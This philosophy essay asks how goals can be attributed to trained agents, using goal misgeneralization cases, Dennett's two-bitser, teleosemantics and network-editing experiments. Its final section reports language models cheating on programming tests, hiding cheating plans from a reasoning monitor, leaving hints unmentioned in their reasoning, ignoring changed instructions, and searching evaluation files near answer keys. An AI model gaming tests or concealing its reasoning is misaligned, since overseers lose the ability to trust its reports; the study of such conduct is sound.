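A dispositional criterion is useful only if an agent's responses to new disturbances would follow some pattern, and a critic can doubt that they would. Training shapes an agent's responses to the situations it meets in training. In very different situations, it may protect different outcomes with no consistent pattern, simply because of how its network happened to turn out. One of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line did worse than an agent moving at random when it had to choose between lines that each appeared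 in only one colour channel. It also strongly preferred purple lines.

If agents were entirely patchworks, their choices would often form cycles. An agent might prefer crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. The scores that Brown and Young gave to objects can't represent such cycles, because the difference between two scores is supposed to determine the odds of choosing one object over the other. For example, if an agent chooses a cross over a ring four times in five, and a ring over a diamond four times in five, the odds are 4 to 1 in both cases. The odds of choosing a cross over a diamond should then be 16 to 1, so the agent should choose the cross about 94 per cent of the time. The scores usually predicted which object an agent would choose more often, although training had not rewarded the agents for being consistent.

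This is good evidence against a thorough patchwork, at least in mazes that differ from the training mazes mainly in the objects they contain. But it shows only that each agent ranks 24 objects fairly consistently, not that it has a single goal. A ranking of objects is also a poor basis for predicting what the agent would do if someone turned its view upside down.

Okasha (2022) argues in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that we can treat an organism as pursuing a goal only if its traits mostly work towards the same end, which he calls unity of purpose. This unity breaks down in an ant infected with a liver fluke. The ant still forages to stay alive, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. This helps the parasite, which needs to get inside a sheep. A biologist who treated the ant as an agent with a single purpose could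 not make sense of its behaviour.

The CoinRun agent's critic (the network that estimates future reward) gave the highest values at the wall, while the agent ran straight through it. This isn't a similar conflict within the agent, because only the training procedure uses the critic, so the critic can't affect what the finished agent does. The mice that went to the cheese in some places and not others are more like the ant.

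### A different goal or a lost skill

Goal misgeneralization requires an agent to keep its skills, but the critic can ask how anyone identifies a skill without already knowing the goal. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes agents trained on Pong, a game in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The agents easily beat the computer opponent, but when the researchers hid its paddle, the agents could no longer return the ball, even though they could still see the ball. In the normal game, the heights of the computer's paddle and the ball have a correlation of 99.6 per cent, so an agent can tell how high the ball is by watching the paddle.

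If such an agent was trying to return the ball and used the other paddle to locate it, it lost a skill when the paddle disappeared. If it was trying to keep level with the other paddle, it lost its target. An experimenter could leave the paddle visible but move it away from the ball. If the agent followed the paddle, by Powers' test it would be controlling its alignment with the paddle. But someone who thought it was trying to return the ball could still say that the paddle had misled it, as a flare might mislead a missile aimed at an aircraft.

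Researchers sometimes classify the same kind of failure differently, as goal misgeneralization or as a loss of skill. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes as goal misgeneralization a case in which an agent learned to reach a fixed corner past a fixed patch of lava, then got stuck when the positions changed. Shah and colleagues would call this a loss of skill. They count an agent as having a skill if a little further training would make it do the task well, regardless of what it is aiming at. If the Pong agent quickly learned to return the ball with the paddle hidden, it would have had the skill in this sense, but this would not show that it had been trying to return the ball before.

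We may call an agent "stuck" only because we think it should be somewhere else. If someone moves the agent a few squares and it goes straight back, then on a control criterion it is holding its position. Shah and colleagues can exclude this case because they count only non-trivial tasks as goals, but what counts as trivial depends partly on what interests us.

Animal psychologists have a stricter standard. Okasha explains that Anthony Dickinson counts an action as goal-directed only if the action depends on whether the animal still values the outcome and the animal can learn that a different action now brings the reward. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it has learned to dislike is acting out of habit. The agent that followed a bad guide while its score fell did not learn that following no longer brought reward, and the CoinRun agent, which has no memory, can't learn anything after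 training. By this standard neither agent has a goal, so neither can have the wrong goal. But Okasha thinks the learning requirement is too demanding even for animals, and it would also exclude the homing torpedo.

Language models raise the same problem. Arghal and colleagues let their model see the whole grid partly because models that saw only part of one kept retracing their steps, which made it hard to tell whether they lacked skill or weren't pursuing a goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that we can usually guess an animal's drives, such as feeding or fleeing, and infer its beliefs from its behaviour. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, so many combinations of the two can fit its behaviour.

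### Before anyone moved the coin

On an observed-behaviour criterion, the CoinRun agent had no definite goal when its training ended, because its behaviour so far was equally consistent with aiming for the coin, aiming for the wall and moving right. It would have acquired a more definite goal when the experimenters moved the coin. This is hard to believe, because moving the coin changed nothing in the agent. On a dispositional criterion, it was already true that the agent would run past a coin in the middle of a level. The experiment only revealed this, so the earlier uncertainty about the coin was underdetermination rather than indeterminacy.

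This answer is more secure for the CoinRun agent than it would be for Scheffler's dog. A dog may lose its goal when someone opens the door to test it, but a network without memory, once trained, stays the same throughout the test. Experimenters can restart it and try one disturbance after another on the same agent. In principle, they could work out how it would respond to any screen.

What the training data leave open is different from what the agent leaves open. Armstrong and colleagues used an algorithm that compared the training data with images from 50 new levels, for which it received no rewards, and produced two reward functions that fitted the training data. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training with the coin as its reward, their new agent got the coin in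 71.70 per cent of levels, and it turned back for the coin in the level where the old agent had kept jumping at the wall. The original training data did not show which reward the developers meant, but the old agent was already disposed to run right.

On a dispositional criterion, a goal is only as definite as the agent's dispositions. If "run right" and "get away from the start" fitted the agent's response to every possible screen equally well, there would be no fact about which was its goal. Such ties are probably rare, since an experimenter can usually build a level in which two goals require different actions. Two goals are more likely to differ only in levels so strange that the agent's response to them seems irrelevant, which brings back the question of which disturbances count.

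### Dennett's two-bitser

*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) gives a reason to doubt that there is one right answer to what an agent is aiming at, though critics and defenders of control criteria both tend to assume there is. Dennett describes the coin checker in an American vending machine, which he calls a two-bitser. A quarter puts the two-bitser into a certain state, and the machine accepts the coin. A good enough slug puts it into the same state, and then it has made a mistake.

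If someone ships the two-bitser to Panama, it will accept quarter-balboas, which are legal tender there and have the same effect on it as quarters. Dennett thinks that whether this is a mistake depends on the machine's job. Once people have chosen it to detect quarter-balboas, accepting them is correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. If it is unclear which job the machine has, Dennett thinks there is no deeper fact about what its state means.

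Another studio could similarly put the CoinRun agent into a racing game, where the first to reach the end wins and the coins are only decoration. The agent would run past the coins exactly as it did before, but now it would be playing well.

One objection is that the two-bitser only detects things and doesn't correct anything. On a control criterion it therefore has no goal, and the example is about what a state means, not what a system is aiming at. The racing game avoids this objection but faces another, because the agent makes progress to the right in both games and only its usefulness to the owner has changed. A defender of control criteria can say, as with the thermostat with the faulty dial, that the agent's dispositions determine what it is aiming at, while the owner's purpose determines whether it is making a mistake.

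However, this reply leaves little room for the agent to make mistakes of its own. If we judge a two-bitser by its dispositions alone, it is a detector of anything that affects it the way a quarter does, and it makes a mistake only when it breaks.

Other philosophers object that a two-bitser's states mean something only because people use it, whereas people's thoughts have a meaning of their own. Dennett replies that people are in much the same position, with natural selection as their designer. He also connects his view with Quine's general thesis that meaning is indeterminate. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thought this connection made Dennett unnecessary enemies, because Quine's thesis has almost nothing to do with Dennett's serious interests. Accepting that the two-bitser's job is sometimes unclear doesn't require a general theory of meaning.

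Rajcic and Søgaard think that several accounts of a system's intentions can be equally valid if each predicts the system's behaviour well in its own context. That may be true of some systems, but it is less persuasive for the CoinRun agent. "It wants the coin" predicts the agent's behaviour well in the training levels, but "it runs right" predicts it equally well in those levels and much better in other levels.

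### More or less goal-directed

Perhaps an agent can also be partly directed at something. The biologist Daniel McShea argues that goal-directed things move within something larger that guides them, as a bacterium follows a gradient of food. He and others think goal-directedness comes in degrees, so a system has more of it if it can recover from more kinds of error and reach its goal from more starting points. Tugby finds this plausible. It fits his view that goal-directedness is a power, because dispositions also come in degrees, as when a wine glass is more fragile than a mug.

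Some trained agents are well described as having a goal to some degree. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in short runs, and its behaviour fell somewhere between wanting shields for their own sake and not wanting them for their own sake, so insisting on one or the other would be artificial.

One difficulty is that any measure of degree depends on which disturbances are tested. Suppose a mouse finds the cheese in nine out of ten places near the corner and in one out of ten places further away. Tested on ten near places and ten far ones, it succeeds half the time. Tested on ten near places and thirty far ones, it succeeds 30 per cent of the time. An investigator could weight each place by how often the mouse will encounter it in use, but the result would then depend partly on where the mouse is used.

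Knowing how goal-directed a system is also does not show what it is directed at. When a system has what McShea calls a guiding field, as the torpedo does in the ship's noise, that field may help identify the goal. But Vulcan had no such field, and if the irregularities in Mercury's orbit count as the astronomers' guide, then the guide does not identify the goal.

### Fact or projection

Okasha asks whether statements about goals are objectively true, or whether we project goals onto the world. If we do, this might be a bias that scientists should get rid of, or it might still be useful. His doubts about objectivity come partly from the variety of things that people have called goal-directed. A tadpole becomes a frog, a salamander regrows a leg and a salmon returns to its native stream, but understanding how one of these works doesn't help us understand the others. Perhaps they have nothing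 in common except that they remind us of someone trying to do something. Psychologists have also found that people tend, from an early age, to see purposes where there are none.

He gives the example of *Portia* spiders, which make long detours to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it. Experiments show that they follow a simple rule based on the horizontal lines they can see, although they seem to scan the ground and plan a route. Someone who watched the CoinRun agent get past monsters to the coin could easily make the same mistake.

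But the spiders only show that behavior can look like planning when it isn't. They still reach their prey by different routes, and control criteria don't require planning. Okasha may also be too quick to say that goal-directed processes have little in common. A thermostat and a driver in a crosswind work very differently, but Powers' equations apply to both and yield testable predictions.

The projection view also makes it hard to explain how people can be so wrong about goals, since it holds that goals exist only in the minds of observers. Viewers who watched a volunteer's pen on a whiteboard thought he was drawing kangaroos, when he was actually keeping a knot over a dot. People who watch the CoinRun agent in its training levels will naturally think it wants the coin, and moving the coin shows they are mistaken. Such corrections show that some descriptions of an agent's goal are worse than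 others, but they don't show that only one description is best.

Okasha thinks that observable behaviour leaves the goal too open, but he does not conclude that goals are never objective. He thinks that adding hypothetical behaviour might help, but that looking inside the system would be better. If goal-directed processes have something in common, he thinks the most promising candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps cause the behaviour.

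## Whether inner states or training history settle the goal

Okasha notes that researchers who study animal minds call behaviour goal-directed only if it results from a mental representation of a goal state. Such a representation might settle what an agent is aiming at when its behaviour leaves the answer open. Alternatively, an agent's goal might depend on its history, particularly on what evolution or training rewarded. These proposals are hard to separate, because something has to make an inner state represent one thing and not another, and that may be the agent's history.

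### A represented goal

In 1979, Frederick Adams proposed that inner states settle the goal, in machines as well as animals. As Tugby explains, Adams held that a representation of the target guides a feedback system, so the system needs no signal from the target itself. It compares what it senses with the represented goal state and acts on the difference. A thermostat's dial setting represents the temperature to reach. If the boiler breaks down, the room may never reach 20 degrees, but the dial is still set to 20, so on Adams's account 20 degrees is still the goal.

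Powers had also put the reference value inside the system, but he defined it as a value of the system's own sensor signal, which a flare or a forged Vermeer could match. A representation can be of the object itself. If a missile's inner state represents an aircraft, the missile fails when it hits a flare, however well the signal matches. An inner state might also represent a planet that doesn't exist.

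Woodfield thought that talk of representation in such simple machines was only a metaphor taken from minds. The thermostat can't read the number on its dial. Defenders of feedback can't appeal to the owner's ability to read it, because they want the goal to be a property of the machine itself.

The thermostat with the faulty dial is set to 20 but holds the room at 25. If the dial's position represents the printed number, the thermostat has a goal of 20 and fails to reach it, but then its goal depends on what somebody printed on the dial. If the position represents whatever temperature it makes the thermostat hold, the goal is 25 and the thermostat succeeds. In that case, we can't learn anything about the goal from the dial that we couldn't learn by testing the thermostat.

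Ehring objected that the appeal to representation is circular. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, explains how a circle can arise. A representation can be wrong, and many philosophers explain this by saying that it has a function it can fail to perform. But Adams was one of those who explained functions by goals. Put together, these views would give:

1. A part of a system has a function if it contributes to the system's goal.
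2. A system has a goal if one of its inner states represents that goal.
3. An inner state represents something if it has the right kind of function.

Adams replied to Ehring in 1986. In *The Role of Intention in Intentional Action*, Adams and Mele (1989) favour the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of how inner states get their content, which offers two ways out of the circle. In a 1981 book, Dretske explained content by information, roughly as smoke carries the information that there is a fire. This explanation doesn't mention functions. But Adams and Mele use "information" in a strict sense, in which nothing can carry false information, so a dial set to 20 in a cold room doesn't carry the information that the room is at 20. In a 1988 book, Dretske relied more on learning, arguing that an inner state gets its content partly from the job that learning gave it. This breaks the circle because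 the job depends on the system's past and not on its present goals, but we then need to know a system's history to say what its inner states represent.

### Inside a maze-running network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a goal inside one of the mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The mouse is a network with 3.5 million parameters that takes in a picture of the maze and gives a probability for each move. During training, its cheese was always in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right of the maze.

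The researchers first studied the mouse's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes that each had a "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. A statistical model that used three distances, such as the distance from the decision square to the cheese, was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the mouse's choice even after the researchers accounted for walking distance. They conclude that the mouse has several goals and that its surroundings determine which one it pursues, but using the three distances removed only about two-fifths of the prediction errors.

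Next they examined a layer about halfway through the network. Its activity consists of 128 grids of numbers, called channels, each 16 by 16 and laid out like a coarse map of the maze. By looking at pictures of these grids, the researchers found 11 channels that had high values wherever the cheese was. This could have been a side effect with no influence on the mouse's moves, so they tested it by swapping activity between mazes:

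1. Run the network on one maze and record its most likely move at the decision square.
2. Run it on a second maze and copy the activity of the 11 channels.
3. Run it on the first maze again, but replace the activity of those channels with the copy.
4. Check whether the most likely move has changed.

If the channels matter because they encode where the cheese is, replacing their values with values from another maze with the cheese in the same place should rarely change the mouse's move. Across 200 mazes, such replacements changed the most likely move in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent when the other maze had the cheese elsewhere. The channels therefore seem to affect the mouse mainly by conveying the cheese's position, though they convey other information too. The 40 per cent figure is hard to interpret by itself because the same move must sometimes have suited both cheese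 positions.

Mini and colleagues then tried a simpler change, setting a single number in channel 55 to a high value, as if there were cheese at that point on the map. The layer contains 32,768 numbers, but changing this one was often enough to make the mouse walk past the real cheese to the chosen area. At other times the mouse ignored the chosen area, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, the researchers removed the cheese and targeted every square in turn. For each target, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct route, which allows a fair comparison between long and short routes. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At those averages, the mouse has a 1.3 and 2.6 per cent chance, respectively, of completing a ten-step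 route without a wrong move or a pause, though it can still turn round after a wrong move and get there. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find. The edits also worked less well the further the target was from the mouse's usual path to the corner.

In these last trials the mouse headed for cheese that did not exist, and the researchers knew which inner state made it do so. The cybernetic account never identified a comparable inner state behind the search for Vulcan.

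### The thermometer and the dial

The 11 channels that Mini and colleagues call goal representations may not be the kind of representation Adams needed. A control loop contains a signal for how things are and a reference for how they should be. Turning down a thermostat's dial and holding a match to its thermometer both switch off the heat, but only turning the dial changes the goal. The 11 channels show where the cheese is, so they are more like the thermometer. Editing channel 55 would then give the mouse a false belief about the cheese without changing its goal.

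Another of their experiments supports this reading. They recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the same maze and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Adding it had no effect on the mouse's pursuit, although it should have made the mouse keener if the vector set how much the mouse wanted cheese. The result fits better if the vector only indicates that there is cheese at a certain place, since adding the same information again should make little difference.

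They also made a vector for the top right-hand corner, by comparing mazes that differed in how high the mouse could get on that side. Adding it drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse any less likely to go there. If the vector controlled the mouse's preference for the corner, subtracting it should have weakened that preference. Perhaps the preference is spread across the whole network, in the way it turns any picture into moves, and no single part represents it.

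*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found inner states that concern the future. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The researchers could tell from the network's activity which way the agent would push a box from a given square several moves later. They could also get the agent to follow another route by changing this activity to encode it. These states are more like an intention than channel 55 is, because they represent something that hasn't happened yet. But they represent the boxes' route, and an agent can change that route without changing its goal.

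The thermometer and the dial may also not be separate parts. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) notes that standard accounts of reinforcement learning treat an agent's description of the world and its view of what is desirable as distinct components, and proposes a theory in which both arise together from the agent's goal. If trained networks work like this, the mouse may register cheese as distinctly as it does only because cheese is worth something to it, and there may be no answer to whether channel 55 belongs to its beliefs or its desires. However, this is a theory about agents in general, not a finding about the internals of any network.

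### Is this a new kind of evidence?

An edit to channel 55 works much like Powers' test. The researchers interfere inside the network instead of in the maze, but they still judge the result by where the mouse goes.

Editing a network's inner states is still very useful. Moving real cheese changes everything in the network that responds to cheese, whereas a swap can change 11 channels and leave the rest alone. A swap can therefore separate explanations that no change to the maze could. We can also learn about mechanisms this way, which helps us predict what the mouse will do in untried mazes. If two agents behaved identically in every possible maze but had different mechanisms, an edit could reveal the difference. If a goal is just a disposition to behave in certain ways, these agents have the same goal, but Adams could say that their goals differ if he could say what their inner states represent.

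The edits don't answer that question for channel 55. Mini and colleagues say that it tracks cheese because it has high values where the cheese is, but cheese was the only thing to find in those mazes. The channel might respond to any yellow object, or to any small patch that differs from the walls and paths. Showing the network other objects would narrow down the possibilities. But if the channel responded to both cheese and yellow gems, we would still have to decide whether it represents yellow things or represents cheese and responds to gems in error.

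### The frog and the fly

Philosophers have discussed this problem for decades using the example of a frog. When a fly passes, the frog's nervous system enters a state that triggers its tongue to shoot out. Bergman lists three things this state might represent: a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving object. An air gun pellet can also cause the state, though few people would say the state represents pellets.

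One approach, *teleosemantics*, appeals to history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, on these theories, what a mental state represents depends at least partly on biological functions. Most defenders take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood kept its owner's ancestors alive, and it still has that function when it fails. Similarly, the frog's inner state can represent food even when only a pellet is present, because earlier states of this kind were selected for helping frogs get food.

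History therefore provides a standard of success that does not depend on a designer or on what the animal would do in other circumstances. It gives a plausible answer for Ehring's bird, which always wounds its prey but never kills it. If the bird's ancestors lived on what they killed, the purpose of its hunting is to kill, even if nothing in its present behaviour shows this.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that selection can't distinguish between properties that always occurred together. If all the small, dark, moving things in the ponds where frogs evolved were flies, the same frogs would have survived whether we describe their target as flies or as small, dark, moving things. Their evolutionary history would then leave open what their inner states represent, just as their behaviour does. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* calls this lack of determinate functions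 the main objection to teleological theories. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* traces the objection to 1990 and holds that, despite many replies, nobody has answered it satisfactorily.

Part of the answer comes from a toy described by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Balls fall through a series of progressively smaller holes, so only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small, because their size gets them through the holes. Two properties can always occur together while only one of them makes a difference. Flies helped the frogs survive because they were food. Being a fly made no further difference, and a dark pellet would have been no use to them.

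But being small, dark and moving also made a difference, because those features set off the frog's inner state. When a small dark moving thing crossed the frog's view, the frog's nerves fired, its tongue shot out, food reached its stomach and it survived. Each step helped cause the next, so selection favoured all of them, and we still need a reason to say the inner state represents one step rather than another.

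Ruth Millikan looks at the parts of the frog that use the signal. The tongue and stomach can do the jobs they evolved to do only if there is food in front of the frog. Millikan therefore takes the signal to mean something like "food there", so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Karen Neander looks at the parts that produce the signal. The visual system's function is to respond to things with a certain size, darkness and movement, so she takes the signal to mean that such a thing is there. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly but is unlucky that the pellet isn't edible.

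Neander's answer fits how scientists explain an animal's vision, by the visible features its nerves respond to. Millikan's fits the explanation of why snapping benefits the frog. Both explanations are good, but they explain different things. Millikan's seems more relevant to what the frog is aiming at, since a frog gains nothing by catching small dark objects as such. But the two philosophers could agree on every event in the history of frogs and still disagree about whether the frog makes a mistake, so the history alone doesn't settle the question.

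### Coin, wall and training

Defenders of teleosemantics allow inner states to get their functions from processes other than natural selection. Dretske allowed conditioning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and others allow learning more generally. Training a network is quite like conditioning, because it strengthens whatever led to reward. Training adjusts one network many times rather than selecting among many that reproduce, but Garson has argued that selection requires only that some things last longer than others, not that they copy themselves.

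The coin and the wall always occurred together in the CoinRun agent's training, as flies and small dark moving things did in the frogs' ponds. Sober's distinction still separates them, because only the coin earned points. If the coin had been somewhere else, the agent would have earned its points there. Training therefore selected for reaching the coin. We know more here than biologists usually do, because somebody wrote the reward rule and we can read it.

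But running right also made a difference, because it took the agent to the coin. The agent saw a level, ran right, touched the coin and got the points, and training then strengthened what it had done. Someone who reasons like Millikan will pick the coin, because seeing the level and running right led to reward only when there was a coin at the end. Someone who reasons like Neander will ask what the network came to respond to, which seems to be pits, monsters and walls, and hardly coins at all. We therefore face the same problem as with the frog, even though we know the agent's whole training history.

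Choosing the coin is awkward because the agent would have the goal of reaching it even while running past one, and would do nothing to protect that goal. Bedau complained that control criteria give a defective system the wrong goal instead of letting it fail at the right one. Relying on training history creates the opposite problem. If an agent's goal is always what its training rewarded, then a trained agent can't have the wrong goal, and every case of goal misgeneralization becomes a failure to reach the right one. The 100 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a yellow line would all have that line as their goal, including those that preferred a gem to a line of another colour. That may be a fair account of what the agents are for, but it doesn't help predict what they will do.

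The 100 agents' training histories may differ in detail. Training may have strengthened a detector for green light in one agent and a detector for red in another, which would allow their inner states to represent different things. But a researcher would have to look inside an agent or test its behaviour to find out which detector training strengthened.

It is also unclear how much of an agent's training history helps determine its goal. Some philosophers say that only recent selection gives a trait its function, so penguins' flippers are for swimming even though they evolved from forelimbs used for flight. On that view, the agents that Brown and Young trained on one object and then another should have only the second as their goal, yet features of the first still attracted them.

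In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin uses training history to decide which machine-learning systems are agents. He compares reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a system learns to give the right output for each separate input, such as the correct label for a photograph. Both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to their inputs, but reinforcement learning also accounts for how an output affects the system's later inputs. It can therefore strengthen a step that brings no immediate reward but leads to a coin later. Butlin argues that systems trained this way are agents, while those trained only by supervised learning are not.

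The CoinRun agent's training history is a good reason to take its goals more seriously than those of a program that labels photographs. But training history bears more on whether a system has goals than on which goals it has, since the agent would qualify as having goals whether it learned to run right because that leads to the coin or because that leads to the wall. Language models have a mixed history, since they first learn to predict text and then usually go through some reinforcement learning.

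### Copies and infants

Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the numbers that make up the CoinRun network. The new agent would run right, jump over pits and ignore coins just as the old one does, but it would have no training history. Defenders of teleosemantics generally accept that two physically identical creatures can differ in what their mental states refer to, so they could say that the new agent isn't aiming at anything. Cybernetic theorists would disagree because, as Tugby explains, they regard a goal as a "here-and-now" property, which even a system that came about by accident could have. The difference between the two agents hardly matters to someone deciding whether to deploy one of them.

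Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, try to keep a standard of error without relying on history. They start from the fact that a living body keeps itself going. The heart's function is to pump blood because the lungs, liver and other organs depend on it now, and it depends on them. They argue that an animal's habits also depend on and sustain one another. On their account, an action is directed at a goal if the animal starts it with respect to that goal, adjusts it to disturbances, and ends it in a way that makes sense, for example by moving on after success or by giving up. An error is a clash between the animal's own habits and goals.

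They apply this to a mistake that infants make. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and each time the infant finds it. Then the adult hides it at place B in full view, and the infant reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama think that the infant's behaviour is directed at a goal and that the error comes from poor coordination between goals and habits. The error closely resembles that of a mouse that goes to the corner where the cheese used to be. But the mouse doesn't sustain itself, and during training it never had to end an action, because the program stopped the run as soon as the mouse reached the cheese. By their standard the mouse probably has no goals, so it can't have the wrong one. Their standard would also exclude the homing torpedo, as Dickinson's standard for animals does.

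### Goals in words

A language model that acts as an agent usually receives its instructions in writing. These tell us what the user wants, but to find out whether the agent has the same goal, we have to change the instructions and see whether its behaviour changes too. When Menon and colleagues changed their agents' instructions from making profits to cutting emissions, some models kept making profits.

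Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. If this text describes the process that leads to the action, researchers could learn a model's goal from it far more easily than from a grid of numbers. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether the text does describe that process in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A, followed by a new question. The models often switched to A when it was wrong and wrote a plausible argument for it without mentioning the pattern.

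Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They added hints to the questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. They also trained a model in settings where it could earn reward by choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to choose those answers nearly every time, but in most of the settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

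Written reasoning can still be useful evidence, even though these results show that it leaves things out. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied a model that cheated on programming tasks by passing the tests without solving the problem. It often wrote down its plan to cheat, and a second model that read this reasoning caught far more cheating than one that saw only the actions. When the researchers penalized the model for writing such plans, it kept cheating but largely stopped writing them down. A stated plan to cheat is therefore good evidence that a model has that aim, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it doesn't, especially if training has penalized the model for stating such plans. All these models are now old, and the figures may not apply to newer ones.

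Researchers can also edit a model's written reasoning, much as Mini and colleagues edited channel 55 in the maze network. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then let the model finish. On some tasks the answer often changed, so the model was relying on the text. On others it hardly ever changed, which suggests the model would have given the same answer whatever it had written. Both kinds of edit can show that an inner step matters, but not what the whole process is aiming at.

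Investigators of real incidents have to infer an agent's aims after the fact. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, which examined the conduct of a large number of agents during an OpenAI evaluation. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answer keys. This conclusion has to be tentative, because an agent with either motive would have reason to search through much the same files, and what it wrote while working might not reveal its motive. A controlled rerun could distinguish the two motives, because an agent that wanted the answer keys should keep searching after it learned how the scoring worked, while one that only wanted to understand the scoring should stop.
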